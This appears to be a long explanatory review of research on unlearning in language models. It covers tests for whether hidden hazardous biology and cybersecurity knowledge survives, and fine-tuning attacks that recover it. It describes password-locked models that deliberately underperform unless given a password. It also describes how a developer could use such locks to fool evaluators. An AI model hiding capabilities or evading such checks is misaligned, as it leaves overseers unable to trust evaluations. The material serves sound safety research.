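Retraining Who's Harry Potter on the Potter books left it unclear whether the model had recovered hidden knowledge or learned the material again. Evaluators have tried to tell the two apart by measuring how quickly a model recovers. If it needs only a few training steps or examples, it presumably knew the material already. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that this test has no reliable baseline. A simple fact may be quick to learn from scratch, so fast recovery doesn't prove that the model knew it. Slow recovery doesn't prove removal either, because some unlearning methods work by slowing fine-tuning down. They instead train the model on one set of facts and test it on another.

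### Retraining on other facts

The evaluator starts with independent facts that the model knows. Facts are independent if knowing all but one of them doesn't help someone guess the last. The evaluator randomly splits the facts into two sets, T and V, and the developer applies the unlearning method to both. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V, which Deeb and Roger call retraining on T.

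For example, T might contain the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and V the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Nobody could work out the second date from the first. If the model gets the second date wrong after unlearning but answers correctly after being retrained only on T, the date was probably still in the weights.

Training on T can improve the model's answers on V because the same unlearning process acted on both. Suppose unlearning left the model with a general tendency to answer questions about dates wrongly. Training on the dates in T weakens that tendency, so the dates in V become accessible too. If unlearning instead erased the dates, the model still has to guess the ones in V after training on T.

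The split also allows a stronger attack. When the training and test material overlap, the training set has to stay tiny, like the five or ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used. With independent facts, the attacker can make several training passes over hundreds of examples without teaching the model the test answers.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by comparing our world with an imagined one where a fact is different. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948 in our world and 1949 in the imagined one. In each world, a developer trains a model and then unlearns the founding year in the same way. If unlearning removed the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds, though they may still differ by chance because training is partly random.

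Let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. Then U has fully removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

where I is again mutual information. The definition only suits questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. A model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out the Middle Ages, but it can't choose between 1948 and 1949 without having learned the date.

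Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, but an attacker's accuracy gives a lower bound. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who gets 90% of such questions right has shown that the weights hold at least 0.53 bits per answer on average. Low accuracy gives no matching upper bound, because a better attack might extract more. Accuracy far below chance also indicates remaining information. A model that had learned to avoid the right answer would always choose 1949 and score zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could infer the correct year.

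The developer's goal is then to find the unlearning method that holds up best against the strongest attack:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\,\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

The developer unlearns T and V, the attacker uses T to modify the resulting model, and the evaluator measures accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this accuracy, and the developer chooses the unlearning method that minimizes the attacker's best result. Retraining on T is only one possible attack, so it can show that a method fails but not that it withstands every attack.

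### What came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They built four datasets, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The model already knew the facts in three of the datasets from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. They taught it the facts in the fourth by fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Facts | Source of the knowledge | Retain set |
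|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subject areas in T and V | Pretraining | Five other subject areas |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Fine-tuning | MMLU questions |

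They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a simple method that trains the model on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested with four-option questions, because unlearning should remove a fact regardless of how it is phrased. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

Their main measure is the recovery rate:

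$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The evaluator retrains the original model in the same way as the unlearned one, because training on the question format can raise any model's score. Without this step, the evaluator might mistake a gain from learning the format for recovered knowledge.

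On all three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. With RMU on Years, accuracy on V after retraining stayed high even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP, so their results don't depend on their own version of RMU.

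The MMLU result is particularly hard to explain as new learning. T covered four subject areas and V covered a fifth, so training on facts about electrical circuits, for instance, would have had to teach the model something about political leaders.

### How to read a recovery rate

Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after retraining, and the unlearned model scores 30% before retraining and 63% afterwards. The recovery rate is then 63/70, or 90%.

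That figure is flattering to the attacker, because guessing alone gives 25% on four-option questions. A model with no knowledge of V would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

$$\frac{63-25}{70-25} = \frac{38}{45} \approx 84\%.$$

The same correction would lower a recovery rate of 88% to about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. The correction matters more when the recovery rate is low.

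Some later studies report the rise in accuracy instead. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reuses the test and subtracts the unlearned model's accuracy before retraining from its accuracy afterwards, which gives 33 points in the example. This number can make weak unlearning look robust. If a method lowered accuracy only to 60% and retraining raised it to 63%, the rise would be three points, but the recovery rate would still be 90%.

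Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also report the rise, and their results contain a real example of the problem. On biology questions, accuracy rose by almost the same amount for two of the methods they tested, 7.3 and 7.6 points, but one model ended at 39.5% and the other at 29.7%, much closer to guessing.

Their experiments, which applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained it on T, also provide an independent check on the original finding. The table adds recovery rates calculated from the accuracies they report. These rates are approximate because the study gives the original model's accuracy only before retraining.

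| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After retraining on T | Recovery rate | With chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 78% | 64% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 94% | 91% |

Two of the three results match what Deeb and Roger found. The biology result is lower, but that run also did the most general damage to the model, cutting its overall MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. Some of the missing accuracy may therefore come from that damage rather than from the removal of particular facts.

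### Facts from pretraining and freshly taught facts

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were both below 35%. If the original model scored about 98%, as it did in a related experiment, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 26%. Correcting for guessing would leave a rate of at most 13%, so these two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned.

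An early version of the study reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the information. In that version's dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result changed. The new result still comes from only one dataset.

A stress test in the same study makes it unlikely that recovery rates are low merely because retraining on T can't recover facts as isolated as random birthdays. If that were the reason, a low rate would be weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. This procedure could only hide the knowledge, because the weights that stored the birthdays did not change.

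They also made the hiding as selective as they could by putting other invented people's birthdays in the retain set, so the model had to output some birthdays but not others. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35% on the forget set and left it at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore recover random birthdays that are still in the weights, though hiding that arises naturally may work differently from deliberate hiding.

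Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. This would be a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which fine-tune the model on new material before testing whether a method can remove it. A method might pass by undoing the fine-tuning but fail to remove knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining. For this reason, *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tests the two kinds of knowledge separately.

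Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of particular training examples, from unlearning, which removes a broader concept or ability. They place TOFU and MUSE's news articles closer to untraining, and WMDP with unlearning. Undoing a small amount of recent training may take only a slight change to the weights, while removing a concept that pretraining spread through the network may take a much larger one.

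*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two cases. It used two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The models already recognised some real faces and landmarks, and the researchers taught them matching sets of invented ones. When they applied NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented material dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real material fell much more slowly.

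Chew and colleagues also prove a result about the cost of forgetting. If a developer taught a model some facts by fine-tuning, the weights from before that lesson lack those facts and keep everything else. A perfect solution therefore exists, although an unlearning method still has to find it. Knowledge from pretraining has no such convenient earlier version. Let γ be how far the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. Under their assumptions, the score on other knowledge must then fall by at least

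$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0,$$

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants that describe how the two scores respond to changes in the weights. When γ is large, the squared term dominates, so doubling the amount of forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum damage. The proof is only as good as its assumptions, which real networks may not satisfy.

Chew and colleagues measured how easily a model stops giving the answers, not whether an attacker could bring them back. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), which has the same limitation, found that basic unlearning methods worked better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods that edit particular stored facts worked better on knowledge from pretraining. These studies make it more plausible that the two kinds of knowledge differ in recovery, but Deeb and Roger measured recovery directly.

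It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning itself. The freshly taught facts in Random Birthdays and the image experiment were also invented, so they may have fewer links to the rest of what the model knows. A researcher could separate the two explanations by mixing invented birthdays into a model's pretraining data and then trying to unlearn them. Until someone does, a method that passes a test on freshly taught facts should also have to pass one on pretrained facts.

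### Whether T can still teach V

The method depends on T revealing nothing about V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this assumption can easily fail. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on others it had never seen.

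Phi-1.5 had never been trained on facts about these authors, so it couldn't have been recovering hidden knowledge. It must have learned patterns that made the remaining answers easier to predict. Some of the gain may also have come from the same author appearing in both training and testing, since the dataset has ten questions per author. In either case, an evaluator who ran this test on an unlearned model could have mistaken new learning for recovery.

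Deeb and Roger ran a similar check on Random Birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on T, and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, six points above chance, and part of that excess is probably luck because this was the best of their results. They could not repeat the check with the same model on the other three datasets, because it had already learned those answers in pretraining.

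This leaves a gap in the evidence, because all the high recovery rates except RMU's on the birthdays come from datasets where nobody measured leakage in this way. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found signs of a shortcut in one of these datasets, WMDP. Among its cybersecurity questions, the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those where accuracy rose after retraining on T, and in 14% of the rest. A model may have learned from T that long answers are usually right, and applied this to V without any knowledge of cybersecurity.

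That shortcut can't explain the results on Years, where the options are all four-digit numbers. A typical question asks what year Juan Carlos became king, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. Recovery on Years was about as high as on WMDP, so shortcuts probably inflated some scores without producing the main result.

Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about prompts. The adversarial strings that Łucki and colleagues used were 100 tokens long, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, so each string could hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that getting 55% of WMDP's biology questions right takes about 1,430 bits, so a string could in principle contain the answers. But the search for these strings used only six questions and had no access to the answers to the rest.

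Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it to optimise a string on seven questions. Adding this string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the memorised answers, as they conclude, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

They recommend that evaluators keep the amount of new information as small as possible and report a budget for it. This makes sense for prompt attacks and for fine-tuning on related material. The amount matters much less when the facts are independent, because even a large T contains nothing about the answers in V.

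Sondej and Yang offer another explanation for high recovery rates. In their experiments, which also split the facts into T and V, unlearning survived retraining when it raised the loss on the retain set by less than 0.1%, while further unlearning was usually reversible. They argue that Deeb and Roger allowed much more damage than this. Retraining on T may then have repaired general biology concepts that unlearning had broken, making the facts in V accessible again.

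If so, the facts were still in the weights and the diagnosis of hidden knowledge stands, but other unlearning methods would not necessarily fail in the same way. The comparison between the two limits is rough because Sondej and Yang describe the earlier limit as a 5% change in the retain loss, but Deeb and Roger applied it to retain accuracy.

### Where the test stops working

Independent facts are hard to find. WMDP contains 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, and many overlap. For instance, two may ask about the same program in slightly different words. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which left 785. Most of the excluded questions were probably usable, but the filter had to be strict to keep the remaining questions independent.

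Sondej and Yang then kept only questions with short answers that their model knew, which left 347. They set some aside for developing their method and used 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions for the final comparison. A fifth of these, about 22 and 33 questions, would make up V. With 22 questions, a single answer changes the score by more than four points. A stricter filter reduces leakage but leaves fewer questions, which makes the results noisier.

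Skills are even harder to test this way. A programmer who learns to write one kind of loop can usually write another, so any two halves of a programming test measure mostly the same ability. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover abilities like coding. This limits what it can show about dangerous capabilities, since carrying out a cyberattack requires skills as well as facts.

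A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence of removal than a high rate is of hiding. Each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, so that uncovering the facts in T doesn't uncover those in V. The stress test with selectively hidden birthdays reduces this concern, but all of that hiding was in the same half of the model. The attacker may also have chosen a poor learning rate. Deeb and Roger tried six for each model, which takes considerably more compute than asking the questions once. Even after true removal, a model might still relearn the facts quickly from new data.

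A developer could also defeat the test on purpose. Suppose that a model gives hazardous information only when the prompt contains a secret password, and that fine-tuning doesn't weaken this requirement. Retraining on T would recover nothing from V, so an evaluator might conclude that the information was gone, even though anyone with the password could still get it.

The objection depends on the lock surviving fine-tuning, and ordinary password locks don't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to restore the hidden abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice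 questions took a few hundred examples, fewer than the 628 in Deeb and Roger's T.

Fine-tuning on one type of problem also restored performance on other types, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Retraining on T relies on the same kind of transfer. Weak examples worked less well, but an evaluator who knows the correct answers in T doesn't have that problem.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not design their locks to resist fine-tuning, so the test could still miss knowledge hidden behind a stronger lock. Deeb and Roger tested one model that its developers had trained to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the information after searching a wider range of training settings. If a future defence withstood every such search, retraining on T could no longer distinguish a well-locked model from one that had lost the knowledge.

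## Why does fine-tuning on other material bring removed knowledge back?

Retraining on T can restore V, but both sets come from the same forget set. Unlearned knowledge also returns after training on text much less related to it. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score with ten examples from the retain set, and Che and colleagues got large gains from a single training step on harmless biology papers. These texts can't have supplied the missing answers, so the training must be reversing something that unlearning did to the model.

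### Early evidence

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to distinguish relearning from ordinary learning by choosing training text that was related to the test questions but didn't contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then retrained it on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". A similar test on TOFU left out particular book titles. In both tests, the omitted names and titles came back more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light. Further unlearning made them harder to recover. Longer retraining didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

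For WMDP, Hu and colleagues picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. In one example, GPT-4 rated a model's answer 8 out of 10 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after retraining on two public articles. These ratings measure how relevant an answer is to the question, so a high rating doesn't establish that the answer would help an attacker.

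Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used even less specific text, fine-tuning unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, answered questions only | After training on web pages |
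|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

The scores after unlearning are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often failed to answer. When the LLMU models did answer, they were usually right, so much of their recovery after fine-tuning on the web pages probably came just from answering more often. This can't explain the RMU results, because those models had also become much less accurate on the questions they answered.

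All four models returned to within two points of their original scores. The web pages may have included some biology, but relearning the subject would be unlikely to bring all four so close to where they started. Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning had taught the models a filter. In most cases, 100 steps of fine-tuning removed it.

### A controlled test with images

A better control would be a model that had never seen the forget set. For hazardous biology, that means training a language model from scratch, so Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers instead in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained their main model, ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes.

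The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. Siddiqui and colleagues chose atypical ones, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The test would have shown nothing with typical aeroplanes, because a model trained on the other aeroplane pictures can recognise a typical one it has never seen.

They then trained a second model from scratch without the 500 pictures. It classified slightly under half of them correctly, so about 50% is the score to expect from a model with no information about these pictures. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's score to roughly the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the retain set alone, for ten passes. The models unlearned with the weakest methods rose to nearly 100% on the forget set, while the model trained from scratch stayed at about 50%.

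The retain set contained none of the forgotten pictures, and the control rules out that the set taught the model to recognise them, so the information must have survived unlearning. One of the methods that failed was Circuit Breakers, which uses the same idea as representation rerouting, the method with the highest unlearning score in the experiment by Che and colleagues.

A simple privacy test, which uses a model's loss to predict whether a picture was in the training data, did not detect the problem. Its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, both on a model unlearned with SCRUB, another method that failed (51.6%), and on the model trained from scratch (52.2%).

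### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models had not moved far enough from the original. Let θ<sub>P</sub> be the original weights and θ<sub>U</sub> the unlearned ones, each treated as one long list of numbers. The L2 distance between them is

$$\lVert \theta_U - \theta_P \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{U,i} - \theta_{P,i})^2}.$$

They also tested linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie between the two. For each mixing weight λ from 0 to 1, they built a model with weights

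$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_P + \lambda\,\theta_U$$

and measured its accuracy. If accuracy stays high all the way along this line, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses in the middle, a barrier separates them. A barrier suggests that the two models solve the task in different ways, while a connected model is more like a slightly altered copy of the original.

Both the distance the weights moved and the presence of a barrier tracked recovery, but distance was the better predictor. SCRUB moved the weights only a short distance and left no barrier, and its model recovered almost completely. A barrier separated the original model from the one trained from scratch. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set fell in between. They moved the weights further than SCRUB did and created a barrier, and their models recovered less. One method designed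 to create a barrier did so but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted retraining less well than methods that moved them further.

A plausible explanation is that the original weights work very well on the retain set. If the unlearned model's weights are still close to the original ones, training on the retain set moves them back, and the model recovers its knowledge of the forgotten pictures as a side effect. This would also explain why the recovery was weaker when the researchers used test pictures the model had never trained on.

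The researchers turned the idea into a method called Weight Dist Reg, which rewards distance directly. In outline, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = L_r(\theta) - \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_P \rVert_2,$$

where L<sub>r</sub> is the loss on the retain set and α sets how strongly training pushes the weights away. A simpler relative, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. After one pass of this repair, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5%, and the retraining attack raised it only to 61.1%.

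The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Weight Dist Reg stopped working on ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect the cause was that they had reused their settings from the smaller network, but they didn't show that better settings would fix the problem. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, the main effect was much smaller. SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the accuracy of the model trained from scratch fell from 67.5% to 63.5%.

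All of this evidence comes from vision models, and some of it may not apply to language models. For instance, rounding the weights to fewer bits has brought back unlearned knowledge in language models but not in these classifiers. The remedy, Weight Distortion, may also work poorly on language models. It damages the whole network and relies on the retain set to repair it, which is feasible when the retain set is the other 49,500 pictures. The small retain sets used for capability removal probably couldn't repair that much damage.

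### Similar sentences

The obvious explanation for language models was that text on a related topic revives the removed knowledge. Text about Harry Potter's friends, for example, might revive the memory of Hermione. In 2025, Hu and colleagues supported this explanation with a benchmark called BLUR, in which closely related text restored more of the removed knowledge than loosely related text, and filler restored the least.

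Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sets of text in that comparison differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought knowledge back about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

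They proposed that syntax matters more than topic, by which they mean the surface form of the sentences. To measure it, they counted d, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another, and defined

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where |s| is the length of a string. Identical strings score 1.

Yoon and colleagues' main experiment used a Llama-2-7B chatbot that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. Each test question gave details about an author, such as a place and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name. They then retrained the model on one of two sets of questions. The topical set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as their genre or the prizes they had won. The look-alike set contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded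 almost like the test questions. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the topical set and 0.45 for the look-alike set.

The look-alike set restored more names than the topical set for all three unlearning methods they tried, even though the topical set's questions mentioned the names. This is the opposite of what we would expect if topic drove recovery. In one comparison, the look-alike set had restored 80% of the names by step 23, while the topical set had restored none at any of the four points they checked, up to step 47. A model that had never trained on the ten authors produced none of the names after fine-tuning on either set. As with the images, this control is strong evidence that the names were still in the unlearned models' weights.

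Yoon and colleagues explain the result by arguing that unlearning mainly suppresses the opening words of an answer. Many of the answers begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning raised the loss much more on the stock phrase than on the name. In their account, training on similar-looking questions restored the model's ability to begin the answer.

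They tested this by writing the opening of the answer into the prompt and letting the unlearned model finish the answer. The model gave the right name about 90% of the time, without any retraining. This test is more convincing than the similarity scores because it changes the supposed cause directly.

If the explanation is right, unlearning should work better when the questions in the forget set are worded differently from one another. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded set, neither training on the look-alike questions nor supplying the stock phrase brought the names back any longer. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. But the look-alike questions imitated the old wording, so the test doesn't rule out recovery through questions worded another way.

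The two training sets also differ in more than syntax, which weakens the comparison between them. The topical questions came from the forget set, so the model had just unlearned them, while the look-alike questions came from the retain set. With only ten forgotten authors, each success rate is based on about ten questions.

Two further experiments avoid part of this problem. In the first, the model had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. Fine-tuning it on look-alike questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored its answers to roughly their original quality. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

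The second used a biochemistry article from WMDP's forget set. Yoon and colleagues rewrote sentences from the article, replacing the key terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "stalactites". About 24 fine-tuning steps on this nonsense almost fully restored the model's answers to questions on the article. Nonsense written in the form of the test questions restored much less, so similarity to the unlearned text, rather than to the test, seems to matter. However, the rewritten sentences kept some of the enzyme names, so they were still partly related to the topic.

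The evidence for the syntax explanation is therefore good where the forgotten text follows a rigid pattern, as TOFU's questions do, but weaker for ordinary prose. In BLUR's WMDP sets, similarity to the forgotten text ranges only from 0.18 to 0.22, and a count of character edits is too crude for such small differences to mean much.

### A few dominant directions

To look for the cause, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis to the activations at each layer. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation between pieces of text, while each of the many remaining directions, the minor components, accounted for very little.

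They then compared the activations before unlearning (h<sub>o</sub>), after unlearning (h<sub>u</sub>) and after retraining on T (h<sub>r</sub>). For each direction v<sub>k</sub>, they calculated how much of the change retraining had reversed:

$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

A recovery ratio of 1 means that retraining fully reversed the change, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Unlearning had mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, where the recovery ratio was often above 0.9. The changes along minor components were smaller, but retraining reversed less of them. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and several other methods.

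Xiao and colleagues also derived the pattern mathematically, using a simplified model of training in which the activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights. If σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance along direction k, unlearning moves the activations along it by a squared distance roughly proportional to σ<sub>k</sub>². After T<sub>r</sub> steps of retraining,

$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

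where c is a positive constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only 3%. Unlearning thus makes most of its changes exactly where retraining reverses them fastest.

The derivation assumes that the retraining text varies along the same dominant components as the forgotten text. This could explain why other material can restore knowledge, since different texts may share these components even when they share no facts. But the researchers retrained only on T, which came from the forget set, so they didn't test the prediction on unrelated text.

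They did test whether unlearning lasts longer when it avoids the dominant components. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), first removes the average activation direction v<sub>0</sub> and the top K − 1 components from each activation:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h\cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

It then computes the unlearning loss on what is left. The table shows accuracy on V after retraining on T, so lower accuracy is better. The base method trains certain layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique, filters common directions out of the weight updates.

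| Facts | Base method | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 58.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years | 51.5% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

MCU lowers accuracy in every row, but by less than four points when used alone. CIR accounts for most of the drop. On cybersecurity, combining CIR with a technique that smooths the loss worked even better than combining it with MCU, bringing accuracy to 28.5%.

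A further comparison supports the explanation. Xiao and colleagues kept everything else fixed and removed either the dominant components, the same number of middle-ranking ones, or random directions. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with the dominant components removed, 36.9% with the middle-ranking ones removed, and 37.6% with random directions removed. The three figures should have been about equal if removing any set of directions were enough. The order was the same on biology, but the gaps were only about three points, and V has about 29 biology questions. Adding MCU to the base method and CIR also reduced the rise in accuracy after retraining on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

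### Do the explanations conflict?

The two accounts from language models are mostly compatible. Yoon and colleagues describe which texts restore knowledge, and Xiao and colleagues describe where in the activations the restoration happens. Xiao's group says the dominant components probably encode syntactic patterns, among other things. Yoon's group found that look-alike questions produced activations and gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than topical questions did. So sentence form may be one of the broad features that unlearning disrupts and retraining repairs.

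The two groups disagree more about the role of topic. Xiao's group expect dominant components to encode topics as well as syntax, so text on the same topic should also restore knowledge, but in the TOFU experiment it restored very little. TOFU's repetitive wording may make syntax unusually dominant, and topic may matter more in ordinary prose. Measuring how far the look-alike and topical sets each move the activations along the dominant components would test this, but neither group did so.

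Syntax can't be the whole explanation, because images have no syntax. Dominant components could in principle explain the image results, since a classifier's activations also have directions of high and low variance, but none of these studies measured them.

MCU is harder to reconcile with the image study. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that methods which change only outputs or activations, without constraining the weights, should struggle to resist retraining, and their own resistant methods lowered test accuracy. The combination of MCU and CIR resisted retraining fairly well while lowering MMLU accuracy by less than 1.5 points. This doesn't directly contradict the image study, because CIR does constrain the weight updates, but it suggests that the direction of a weight change may matter as much as its size. Testing that would require measuring weight distance in the language models too.

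## Do methods built to survive fine-tuning hold up?

Several groups have designed safeguards to survive fine-tuning. The best known is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. TAR had the lowest accuracy after Che and colleagues' attacks, but its model could barely write fluent text.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

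In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) designed TAR with two stages. The first applies ordinary unlearning to the model, using a method similar to RMU. This initial safeguard doesn't have to resist fine-tuning, because the second stage is meant to add that resistance.

That stage consists of an inner loop, which simulates an attacker, and an outer loop, which trains the defence. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop runs for 750 steps. At each step, the program does the following:

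1. It copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, on text from one of several datasets. This is the inner loop.
2. It computes a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, along with the gradient of that loss. If it has simulated several attacks, it averages their gradients.
3. It computes the gradient of a retain loss on harmless text, using the weights from before the attack.
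4. It updates θ with a weighted sum of the two gradients and discards the attacked copy.

The whole procedure approximately solves

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the average is over the simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability. The retain loss combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for moving the activations on harmless text away from their earlier values.

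Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 training steps takes a lot of compute. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treating Δ, the change made by the attack, as a constant. It can then apply the gradient from the attacked weights directly to θ.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a lot. An older approach maximised the attacker's prediction loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack but left it low afterwards, so the attacker only had to keep training. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. With this loss, training eventually blocked the simulated attack at all 64 steps.

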